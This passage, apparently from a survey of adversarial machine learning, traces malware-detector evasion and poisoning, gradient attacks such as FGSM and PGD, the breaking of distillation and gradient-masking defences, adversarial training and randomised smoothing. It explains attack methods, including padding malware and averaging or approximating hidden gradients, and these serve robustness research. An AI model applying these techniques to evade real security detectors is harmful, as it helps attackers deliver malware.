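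Running its models on a server also let Microsoft watch attackers test their files. In a 2019 account of its defences, the company pointed out that attackers now had to either launch their malware untested or reveal it to the defenders in advance.

Malware detection models need frequent retraining, which exposes them to poisoning. Antivirus vendors collect training data from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, and Davis noted that malware writers submit files there too. Vendors therefore have to clean this data before using it. In *Protecting the Protector*, a Microsoft talk at a security conference, Parikh (2018) said that combining several models had removed attack traffic from the company's training data.

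*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) gave outside researchers their first large public dataset for comparing malware detectors, covering 1.1 million Windows files. For legal and safety reasons, it contained measurements of each file, such as its size, its sections and the system functions it uses, instead of the files themselves. The test files were newer than the training files, as they would be in practice. With its false positive rate kept below 0.1%, a simple model made of decision trees missed about 7,000 of the 100,000 malicious test files and raised at most 100 false alarms on the 100,000 harmless ones. With the limit raised to 1%, it missed fewer than 1,800 malicious files but raised up to 1,000 false alarms.

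Anderson and Roth called the dataset relatively "easy" because they included a file as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products had flagged it, and as harmless only if none had. They tested an older public detector on it, which wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless files. They couldn't tell whether the detector's training data was outdated or had been unrepresentative from the start.

Researchers still use the benchmark widely, according to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), although a successor, *EMBER2024* (2025), now exists. But a good score on EMBER shows only that a model recognises ordinary malware. Attackers could also read the EMBER paper. *The Spherical Cow of ML Security*, an essay from AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, says that after the paper was published, malware writers more often added useless, harmless-looking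 imports (references to outside functions) to their files or compressed their code to disguise it. Its author thinks they seldom used the more sophisticated attacks from academic research because these tricks were much easier.

### Models that padding cannot fool

Adding harmless imports to malware can fool a detector for the same reason that adding good words to spam can fool a filter, and the malware usually still runs. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic* (2018) gives the similar example of a detector that trusts programs that start processes from a standard directory. Malware can start a few such processes alongside its usual work.

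A monotonic model rules this out. Let S be the set of features in a file, S′ the set after the attacker has added more, and f the model's malicious score. The model satisfies

**f(S′) ≥ f(S) whenever S′ contains everything in S.**

If adding content to a file can never lower its score, a file that scores above the detection threshold will stay above it after padding, however much the attacker adds and however well they know the model. A model that adds up weights has this property if none of the weights are negative.

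The toy spam filter from Biggio's keynote shows both the benefit and the drawback. If we change the weight of "campus" from −4 to zero, adding the word no longer lowers the spam's score of 6. But a legitimate email containing "start", "year" and "campus", which used to score 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, now scores 3. To deliver it, the operator must raise the threshold to 3, and the spammer can then get through by misspelling "start" and "bang", which also lowers the spam's score to 3. Real training would choose new weights for the other words, but it still could not use any word as evidence that an email is legitimate. Spammers can therefore still evade the filter by removing or disguising suspicious features, although padding no longer works.

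Researchers at Berkeley proposed monotonic models for malware in 2018 and measured a drop of about 13% in the detection rate. Microsoft deployed its first monotonic models later that year. It acknowledged that they caught less malware overall than ordinary models, so it ran both kinds and combined the results. The monotonic models were useful against attackers who had tricked certificate authorities into issuing trusted digital signatures, because they ignore signatures that an ordinary model may treat as evidence of safety. They also resisted attacks that added text from a computer game to malware, which researchers used against the Cylance antivirus in 2019.

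By 2019 Microsoft had three such models, and on about 200,000 devices a month one of them was blocking malware that no other model had blocked. The company didn't say how many false alarms that model caused. The guarantee covers only the monotonic model's own score, so padding may still succeed if low scores from the other models can outweigh it in the final decision.

The model's features must also be monotonic. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) points out that many of EMBER's features are not. One group of features records each byte value's share of a file. If a suspicious value accounts for 100 of a file's 1,000 bytes, adding 1,000 bytes with other values cuts its share from 10% to 5%.

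They tested this with eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files. With EMBER's features, a monotonic tree model resisted every attack on 73.5% of the files, slightly fewer than the 75% for an ordinary tree model. With 40 features chosen because attackers can't easily reduce them, the monotonic model resisted every attack on all the files, but it was much worse at telling malware from harmless software. It scored a random malicious file above a random harmless one 76% of the time, compared with 92% for the ordinary model. An ordinary random forest, another model made of decision trees, reached 95% with the same features and resisted every attack on 98.5% of the files. Against these particular attacks, choosing the right features protected nearly as well as monotonicity, with little loss of accuracy.

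Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) made a larger comparison on Android apps in *More Is Never Less*, retraining the detectors every month on 400 newly labelled apps. The table gives the detectors' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The last column shows the scores when an attacker who knows the model pads every malicious app and the padded apps also enter the retraining data.

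| Type of detector | Ordinary, no attack | Monotonic, with or without attack | Ordinary, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (DREBIN) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 0.0 |
| Decision trees (LightGBM) | 38.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 | 17.4 |
| New design (DeepSets) | 48.1 | 38.4 | 36.7 |

Padding never fooled a monotonic model. Without an attack, however, monotonicity lowered F1 scores by 20% to 65%, and the reduction for DeepDrebin was so large that the ordinary version did better even under attack. The new design had the smallest reduction. It converts each feature into a list of numbers and keeps only the highest value in each position, so harmless features cannot cancel out suspicious ones. Herzog and colleagues did not test attackers who remove suspicious features, and they note that monotonicity does not prevent poisoning.

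Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, argued that antivirus makers choosing between accuracy and robustness are choosing which threats to stop, because a model hardened against disguised malware may miss more of the ordinary kind. Vendors can cope by supervising their models closely and using other tools alongside them, as Microsoft did, but Hoffman doubted that this would still work if defenders relied on many automated systems at once.

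### What a vendor can promise

No detector in these accounts catches everything, so customers need to know what to expect from the one they use. The AI Village essay proposes that vendors state how well a model works, how both sides will measure this, and how quickly the vendor will fix the model if it falls short. The author, who stresses that others at AI Village may disagree, thinks antivirus products already come close to this standard. Vendors give guarantees about missed attacks and false alarms, outside organisations test the products, and contracts set response times for serious failures. Teams retrain such models every few months, days or hours, depending on the application.

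The deadline for repairs matters most when attackers adapt. A stated detection rate is based on past attacks, and it can fall sharply when somebody finds a new way to evade detection. The deadline then limits how long the rate stays low. It does not limit the harm each successful attack can do in the meantime, so customers still need other protection, such as backups against ransomware.

The detection rate is hard to measure because nobody knows exactly how much spam a filter missed in the past hour. User reports are a good substitute, but they arrive late, and their accuracy varies with users' moods. If only one group of customers is under attack, the total number of reports may look normal.

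Averages can also hide a serious weakness. In the essay's example, a product catches 99.995% of all malware but only 99.0% of ransomware, so it misses one in 20,000 malicious files overall but one in 100 ransomware files. Both figures can be true if ransomware makes up no more than 0.5% of the malware. A customer who bought the product mainly to stop ransomware might find it useless, so the promise should include separate figures for the attacks that matter most.

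The vendor may also be unable to repair the model in time. Retraining on one new sample among millions may not change the model's answer. For malware, the vendor can override the model with a manual rule for that file, much as Google's experts did for ads. The essay cites Codex as a case with no such easy remedy. This early code-writing model suggested insecure C code because so much of its training code was insecure. Its developers saw no practical way to correct the training data, and for months they ignored the researchers who contacted them about the problem.

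Vendors also have a reason to avoid such promises, which are expensive to keep. The author believes that teams serving other parts of their own company, such as Gmail's spam team, often keep strict standards because managers watch the results closely. Each consumer of a public product sees only a tiny share of its decisions and usually can't tell an occasional mistake from a model that has stopped working.

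## Gradient attacks and the defences they broke, 2013–2024

Malware writers also hide harmful code in PDF documents. In 2013, one detector for such files seemed to resist padding even though, unlike a monotonic model, it could treat harmless content as a sign of safety. Its designers thought its complicated scoring formula protected it. For a short time, this suggested that nonlinear models, whose scores are more than a sum of weights, might be much safer than the spam filters of the previous decade.

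### A detector that resisted imitation

Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, treated a PDF as a tree of objects, such as pages, fonts and scripts, and recorded which of 6,087 paths through the tree each file contained. They trained support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that separate two groups of examples by the widest possible margin. A linear SVM adds up weights, like the early spam filters. The nonlinear version compares a new file x with stored training files x₁, x₂ and so on:

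**score(x) = sum of aᵢ × exp(−γ × distance(x, xᵢ)²) + b**

The number aᵢ is positive if the stored file is malicious and negative if it is harmless, b is a constant, and γ determines how quickly a stored file's influence fades with distance. In the laboratory, the nonlinear detector caught 99.9% of malicious files and raised 10 false alarms on about 90,000 harmless ones.

Šrndić and Laskov tested evasion by an attacker who knew the model completely but could only add content. They took the harmless file that the detector classified most confidently and copied all its features into 5,000 malicious examples. The linear detector's accuracy fell to about 50%. The nonlinear detector missed 28 of the malicious examples before the attack and 30 after it. (The paper gives the increase as 0.025%, but 2 in 5,000 is 0.04%.) Šrndić and Laskov admitted that they could not rigorously explain this "surprising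 robustness". They suspected that the nonlinear formula hid the features that mattered, and suggested that models which are hard to interpret may also be hard to evade.

The detector did worse on real files. During a ten-week trial with weekly retraining, it missed 1,842 files with identical structure in a single week, and 37% of that week's malicious files got through. The files probably came from one automated source. They scored just on the wrong side of the threshold, and the detector recognised such files once it had trained on them. The earlier test, which copied one harmless file 5,000 times, had covered only a tiny part of what an attacker could do.

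### Searching with the gradient

Later in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov joined a larger group that replaced imitation with a systematic search. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, wrote evasion as an optimisation problem. If g(x) is the malicious score, x₀ the original file and d a measure of how much the attacker has changed, the attacker wants to

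**minimise g(x), so that d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max.**

For PDFs, d was the number of keywords added to the file. The attacker could only increase keyword counts, because removing keywords could break the file.

The search uses the gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the score changes as each feature increases slightly. In a linear model the gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every file. In a nonlinear model it varies from file to file, but anyone who knows the formula can compute it. The attacker starts at x₀, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and computes the gradient again at the new point. If a step exceeds the limit on changes, the attacker moves back to the nearest permitted point. The search ends when further steps barely lower the score.

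Lowd and Meek's spammer looked for the least altered message that would get past the filter. Biggio and colleagues' attacker instead alters the input up to a set limit to push the score as low as possible, so a small change to the threshold won't restore detection.

The attack was tested on PDF malware detectors trained on 500 files, with the false positive rate fixed at 0.5%. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade the linear SVM. The attack also evaded the nonlinear SVM, but it had to add more keywords. An attacker who did not know the model could train a substitute on just 100 files, labelled by querying the target, and did only slightly worse. These detectors counted keywords, while Šrndić and Laskov's original system recorded paths, so the experiment did not retest that system. Still, *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of PDF attacks, credits the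 experiment with first showing that attackers could evade nonlinear malware detectors, contrary to Šrndić and Laskov's earlier report.

Neural networks at first seemed much more robust than either SVM. The reason was that their scores hardly changed over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that rewarded similarity to known harmless files:

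**minimise g(x) − λ × (estimated density of harmless files near x)**

The networks had looked robust only because the first attack got stuck where the score was flat. The extra term, weighted by λ, gave the search a direction to follow there, and the attack succeeded far more often.

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, a detector that anyone could use online. They could reconstruct 135 of its 202 features and alter only 68. PDFrate used a random forest, which has no useful gradient, so they ran the gradient search on their own SVM and submitted the resulting files to PDFrate. The search moved all 100 test files far into the region that the SVM classified as harmless. PDFrate's median malicious score for the files fell from about 100% to between 29% and 34%, depending on the attacker's training data.

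They also tested a defence that PDFrate's designers had proposed, which was to alter some of the malicious training files to resemble expected attacks. It worked when the defender had predicted the right attack, but a model prepared for a different attack showed no resistance.

### Why tiny changes to a picture add up

Researchers working on image recognition discovered the same weakness independently. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label:

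**minimise the size of r, so that the network labels x + r as the target**

Every pixel of x + r also had to keep a brightness between 0 and 1. They couldn't solve this exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's error on the target label, and adjusted the weight until they found a small change that worked. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label various pictures as ostriches. The average distortion was about 0.0065, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. They found such a change for every picture they tried, on every network they studied.

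Random changes were far less harmful than deliberate ones. In a test on handwritten digits, a network still classified 51% of the pictures correctly after heavy random noise had made them almost unreadable. Deliberate changes about one sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the deliberately altered pictures also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different examples. This is why an attack on a substitute model can work on the real target.

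Szegedy and colleagues did not know why this happened, and some researchers blamed the extreme nonlinearity of neural networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the opposite. Networks behave too much like linear models, and a linear model with many inputs is easy to attack. If a picture has n pixels, the average size of a weight is m, and the attacker may change each pixel by ε, the attacker can change the score by

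**ε × m × n.**

In an invented example, a linear classifier gives each of a picture's 10,000 pixels a weight of +0.1 or −0.1 and labels the picture a cat if its score is above 0. One picture scores 5. An attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every other pixel by 0.01, a change of two or three brightness levels. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001, but together they lower it by 10, to −5. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically move by only about 0.1.

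| Pixels | Change in score, attacker chooses directions | Typical change in score, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

The table assumes that the weights stay the same size as pictures get larger, which training doesn't guarantee. But it explains how a classifier can handle noise well and still be easy to attack.

For a neural network, the attacker can use the gradient in place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

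**x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x)**

The loss measures how wrong the network's answer is, and "sign" means that every pixel moves by the full ε, up or down, whichever increases the loss. On a linear model, this is the most damaging change possible within that limit. With ε at a quarter of the brightness range, the attack raised the error rate of a simple classifier that distinguished 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. People could see the change but could still read the digits.

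Real networks are only roughly linear, so the best direction changes along the way. Projected gradient descent, the image version of Biggio and colleagues' search, takes many smaller steps of size α:

**x_next = project( x_now + α × sign(gradient of the loss at x_now) )**

The projection moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this attack a standard test. The test usually starts from a random point within the limit and is sometimes repeated from several starting points.

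A defence that worked against a one-step attack could fail completely against an attack with more steps. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained a network on pictures altered by their one-step method, which cut its error rate on such pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way had no robustness to the multi-step attack when the permitted change was large. The networks had learned to handle only the narrow set of pictures that the one-step method produced. Stronger attacks also reduced the accuracy of one of Mądry and colleagues' own, more robust networks on handwritten digits, from 95.6% against one step to 93.2% against 40 steps and 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starting points.

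They also pointed out that another team's published result could not be right. That team had reported 70% accuracy against changes of up to 0.7 per pixel, having tested with only the one-step attack. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same plain grey square, and no classifier can then tell the digits apart.

### The rise and fall of defensive distillation

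Defensive distillation was the most promising early defence for neural networks. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported that it cut the success rate of an existing attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on small colour photographs. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.37 percentage points.

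The method changes how a network turns its raw scores into probabilities. If the network gives class i a raw score zᵢ, then

**probability of class i = exp(zᵢ / T) / sum of exp(z / T) over all classes.**

*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) describes a defence that trains two networks at a high temperature. The temperature, T, is normally 1, and raising it spreads a network's output probabilities more evenly. The developer trains the first network and records the probabilities it gives for each training example, then trains the second network to reproduce them. The temperature returns to 1 when the second network is in use. The designers hoped that the detailed probabilities would make this network smoother and less sensitive to small changes. They measured gradients up to 10³⁰ times smaller than before.

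With two classes and a temperature of 20, the network needs a gap of 100 between its raw scores to give one class a probability of 99.3%, because exp(100/20) gives odds of about 148 to 1. At a temperature of 1, the same gap gives the wrong class a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The gradient of that probability is just as small, and a computer may round it to zero, which leaves an attack that relies on it with no direction to follow. If the attacker divides the raw scores by 20 before computing the gradient, it becomes usable again. The division doesn't change which class has the highest score, so the attacker is still searching for mistakes by the same classifier.

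In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified a standard attack by reducing the networks' scores and making two other small changes. The modified attack got distilled networks to give a chosen wrong answer on 96.4% of handwritten digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. An operator who had relied on the original 0.45% success rate would have underestimated the expected damage from such an attacker more than 200-fold.

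A few weeks later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three stronger attacks. One limited the number of pixels changed, another the overall size of the change, and the third the largest change to any pixel. All three succeeded on 100% of the pictures, with or without distillation. Carlini and Wagner also attacked distilled networks without using their gradients. They altered pictures until an unprotected network was very confident in the wrong answer, and these pictures fooled the distilled network too. According to Biggio's keynote, Papernot and colleagues themselves later broke distillation in a similar way, by attacking a smoother substitute.

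Distillation stopped the attacks that existed in 2015, and the original experiments were not dishonest or careless by the standards of the time. Its designers measured how well those attacks worked, but readers took the result as a measure of how many mistakes an attacker could find.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Other defences soon repeated the pattern. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018, whose developers claimed, without a mathematical guarantee, that they were robust to attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, an effect the researchers called obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The other two defences used adversarial training.

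Some of these defences processed the picture with a step that has no useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the computed gradient is zero. But because the rounded picture looks much like the original, the attacker can apply the rounding when checking the network's answer and ignore it when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to guide the attack.

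Other defences made random changes to the picture or the network, so that the gradient pointed in a different direction each time. An attacker could average the gradient over many runs. If the useful part of a gradient has size 1 and the random part typically has size 10, averaging 400 runs reduces the random part to 10/√400 = 0.5, which is small enough to reveal the useful direction. Still other defences passed the picture through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient became extremely small or extremely large. The attacker could then rewrite the problem in terms of other variables whose gradients were easier to use.

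Athalye and colleagues also wrote that a tester should be suspicious if a one-step attack beats a multi-step attack, or if an attacker who doesn't know the model beats one who does. If random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses, the search isn't working. An attacker who may change the picture without limit should reach a 100% success rate, because the attacker can replace it with a different picture.

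These warnings became well known, but researchers kept publishing defences that failed. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested thirteen more defences from the three main machine learning conferences. This time most of the designers had tried to build adaptive attacks against their own work, but Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen, reducing accuracy well below the published figures. They had chosen the thirteen as teaching examples, so the result doesn't mean that every defence from those years was equally weak. It does show that knowing about adaptive attacks was not enough. No single attack worked on all the defences, so the tester had to find out what each one depended on and attack that part directly.

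Designers who broke their own defence would have less to publish. They also had to stop testing at some point, whereas an attacker could start from the finished paper.

### Finding out why an attack failed

In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), Pintor, Biggio and colleagues proposed measurements to help testers find such mistakes while an attack is running, each linked to a likely cause and a repair. Biggio's keynote gives two examples. If the loss jumps around when the tester evaluates nearly identical pictures, the defence is probably random, and the tester should average the gradients. The second example is a programming error called "silent success", in which the search finds a picture that fools the model but continues past it and returns a later picture that doesn't, so the software reports a failure. Pintor and colleagues found faulty versions of projected gradient descent in widely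 used software libraries.

They then repeated the evaluations of four published defences, including distillation, and repaired the attacks where the indicators showed a fault. Measured accuracy under attack fell from 94% to 0% for one defence and from 35% to 0% for another. The attacks on the other two needed more than one repair, and accuracy fell from 58% to 36% and then 6% for one defence, and from 38% to 36% and then 9% for the other. After the first repair, a tester could easily have concluded that the last defence was sound, because fixing a real fault in the attack had lowered accuracy by only two percentage points.

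The choice of software matters too. Biggio and other researchers later compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks in about 1,000 configurations, because so many researchers claimed theirs was the best.

A failed attack proves little because it gives a limit in only one direction. For a fixed model and a fixed budget of changes,

**accuracy that a proof guarantees ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any particular attack.**

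Suppose an attack fools a model on 30 pictures out of 100. The model's true robust accuracy on the 100 pictures cannot be above 70%, because anyone can check that the 30 altered pictures fool it. But the attack might have missed adversarial examples for all of the other 70, so the true figure could be anything from 0% to 70%. Running more attacks can only lower the 70% limit. Researchers need a mathematical proof to raise the 0% limit, and they have such proofs only for some models and small changes.

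Hiding the gradient may still stop some real attackers. In most of these tests the attacker has the complete model, and someone with only a few queries might not get past even a broken defence. However, attackers evaded the PDF detectors using a substitute trained on a small sample, and defeated distillation using pictures made on an ordinary network. An operator who wants to rely on an attacker's ignorance needs to test that assumption separately, with an attacker who has realistic access.

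Nicholas Carlini, who helped break many of these defences, was still finding simple errors a decade after the first attacks. In his 2022 slides *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, he complained that researchers could not stop publishing defences "that are broken by undergrads", though he thought the field had become very good at testing defences when people tried hard. In a later talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he demonstrated an attack on a defence that had appeared that year at IEEE S&P, a top computer security conference. The model classified 92% of ordinary pictures correctly. When Carlini ran the designers' own attack on a sample of pictures, accuracy rose to 100%, although an attack is meant to lower it.

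An attacker can always leave a picture unchanged, so a working attack should never raise accuracy on the same set of pictures. Here accuracy had risen, and the designers had offered an explanation in their paper. Carlini reasoned that if following the gradient in one direction raised accuracy, following it in the opposite direction should lower it. He reversed one sign in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

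Carlini said he could usually tell within two days whether a defence for image classifiers worked, because the goal is precise and the gradient shows the attacker where to search. By contrast, people have to look for bugs in compiled software one by one. He doubted that anyone could test a defence for a language model as reliably.

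## The defences that held up, and their cost, 2018–2026

Two defences survived the kind of testing that broke distillation and its successors. Adversarial training makes successful attacks rarer, but testers can measure the improvement only by attacking the trained model. Randomised smoothing comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer.

### Training on the worst case

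Mądry and colleagues turned adversarial training from a trick into a precise goal. If x is a picture, y its correct label, δ a change to the picture and θ the network's parameters, the developer wants to

**choose θ to minimise the average of [ max loss(θ, x + δ, y) over every δ within the limit ].**

The "max" inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimisation outside is the developer's. Training has to solve both at once.

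They applied this to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. The attacker could raise or lower each colour value by up to 8 levels on a 256-level scale. In each training step, the program first attacks a picture with projected gradient descent, making seven moves of 2 levels each from a random starting point within the limit. A value of 120 that starts at 117 might rise to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127, then reach the limit of 128 on the sixth move and stay there on the seventh. The program then adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered picture, using the original's correct label. It attacks the same picture again each time it comes up, because the network has changed since the last attack.

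The worst picture changes whenever the parameters do, so it isn't obvious that training on the current one reduces the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem shows that it does for smooth functions. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, and seven moves find the worst case only approximately, but in the experiments the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily.

The method also depends on the search finding something close to the worst case. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures. The final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they could not rule out rare, isolated points that the search had missed.

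The robust network classified 87.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design without adversarial training. Against a 20-step attack with full knowledge of the network, it got 45.8% right. It did better against attackers with less knowledge, scoring 64.2% on pictures altered to fool a separately trained copy of the robust network and about 86% on pictures altered to fool an ordinary network. Small networks could not learn the task, and on handwritten digits some of them ended up giving every picture the same label.

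### A guarantee from random noise

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the exact guarantee for a method that other researchers had proposed shortly before. The developer trains a network on noisy pictures. To classify a new picture, the system makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, and returns the network's most common answer.

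Let σ be the strength of the noise, p₁ the probability that the network chooses the most common answer for a noisy copy, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. No change smaller than R can alter the system's answer, where

**R = (σ / 2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ].**

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the network classifies 97.7% of the noisy copies as a cat and the other 2.3% as a dog. Then R = 0.25 × [2 − (−2)] = 1.0.

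This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the values. Within a distance of 1.0, an attacker can change one value from black to white, 100 values by about 25 levels each, or 1,000 values by about 8 levels each.

The proof works because an attacker who moves the picture also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which network would suffer most from the move. It is one that divides cats from dogs with a straight boundary at right angles to the direction of the attack. Even for that network, after a move of length d the share of "cat" answers is still

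**Φ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d / σ ).**

In the example, at worst, a move of 0.5 reduces the share from 97.7% to 84.1% and a move of 1.0 reduces it to 50%, so "cat" keeps its majority for any move smaller than 1.0. The argument assumes nothing about how the network works inside, so it applies to networks far too large for other methods of proof.

In practice, the system estimates the probabilities from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which left at most a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee. On ImageNet, a large collection of full-size photographs, this took 110 seconds per picture. Classifying without a guarantee needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the system gave no answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close.

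| Size of change covered | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy guaranteed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

Stronger noise extends the guarantee but hides details that the network needs, so ordinary accuracy falls. The guaranteed distances are also small for ImageNet pictures. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and changing each by 8 levels, the usual limit in tests on CIFAR-10, moves the picture a distance of about 12. None of these guarantees covers such a change.

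### Progress on one benchmark

Researchers needed a common test to compare robust networks fairly, and most now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy against these attacks. Because designers could tune a defence to survive four known attacks, the leaderboard's organisers also invite adaptive attacks. The table shows leading results over time on CIFAR-10 with the limit of 8 levels.

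| Year | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% (20-step attack only) |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2025 | 95.8% | 75.0% |

Mądry and colleagues reported the 2017 figure themselves, and it would probably be slightly lower under AutoAttack. The 2025 figure comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, who used a different type of network from the earlier leaders.

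Much of the improvement came from extra training pictures, which developers now generate with other AI models. When Wu and colleagues trained a smaller network on only CIFAR-10's own pictures, it classified 56.9% of pictures correctly under a 40-step attack and 77.2% without an attack. Training on a mixture of 90% generated and 10% real pictures raised those figures to 73.8% and 94.4%.

The loss of ordinary accuracy has shrunk but not disappeared. The 2025 network does slightly better on ordinary pictures than Mądry and colleagues' unprotected network did, but the best unprotected networks now get nearly 100% right. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes a modest loss as a common trade-off in adversarial training. Attacks also succeed more often on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, Wu and colleagues'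 best network got 82.5% of ordinary pictures right but only 44.1% under attack.

### How far more computing power can go

Adversarial training is expensive because the program has to attack every picture before learning from it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated that a typical ten-step attack makes each training step nine times as costly. They then asked how much further the field could get by spending more. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted the results to a formula:

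**loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E**

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E does not, though higher-quality generated pictures can lower it.

The formula showed that earlier teams had used networks too large for their datasets. A network with less than a third as many parameters as the previous leader, trained with the same computing budget, beat it by about one percentage point. With a larger budget, Bartoldson and colleagues reached the 73.7% in the table.

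The long-term forecast was much worse. Accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, about what people achieve, even with unlimited computing power. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The researchers' best network had needed somewhat more than 10²¹ operations. The forecast is based on a single family of networks, and Wu and colleagues soon did better with another, but only by 1.3 percentage points.

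Part of the remaining gap came from a fault in the test. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best network, and often could not recognise the original object either. Assuming people would recognise every picture the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole test would be about 90.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that the attack had spoiled 727 of the pictures, sometimes by making a different object appear. Without those, the network's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%. Three researchers are a small sample, and they knew what the study was about. Still, a limit of 8 levels clearly doesn't guarantee that the original object stays recognisable.

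The other drawback is that a robust network resists mainly the attacks its developer prepared it for. Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits withstood changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the limit used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that adversarial training also protects mainly against the types of attack used during training. Somebody who puts a sticker on an object isn't bound by a limit of 8 levels per pixel, so whether hardening a model against small changes is worthwhile depends on what real attackers do. Developers later tried adversarial training on language models as well, where it is much harder to define which changes to an input should count.

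### Where attackers have less room

In his October 2025 keynote, Biggio blamed the "small progress" of twenty years partly on the difficulty of testing defences reliably. "Small" seems a fair description of progress in securing image classifiers. Progress on CIFAR-10 has been larger, with the share of pictures on which an attack succeeds falling from 54% to 25% in eight years. But these are tiny photographs in ten classes, the attacker must respect an artificial limit, and attacks still succeed on one picture in four.

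Biggio also called it "tough" to secure models in isolation, except where inputs are simple and attackers are constrained. Two projects from his research group show what is possible in those cases.

In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) worked on DREBIN, the Android malware detector that adds up weights for features such as permissions and system functions. Their version used 10,000 features, but an attacker could not change them freely. Removing a permission can stop the malware from working, and each further change to the program risks breaking it. An attacker therefore wants to change as few features as possible, and starts with those that have the largest weights.

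The defence, called Sec-SVM, puts a cap on every weight during training. If an attacker changes k features, then

**fall in score ≤ k × largest weight.**

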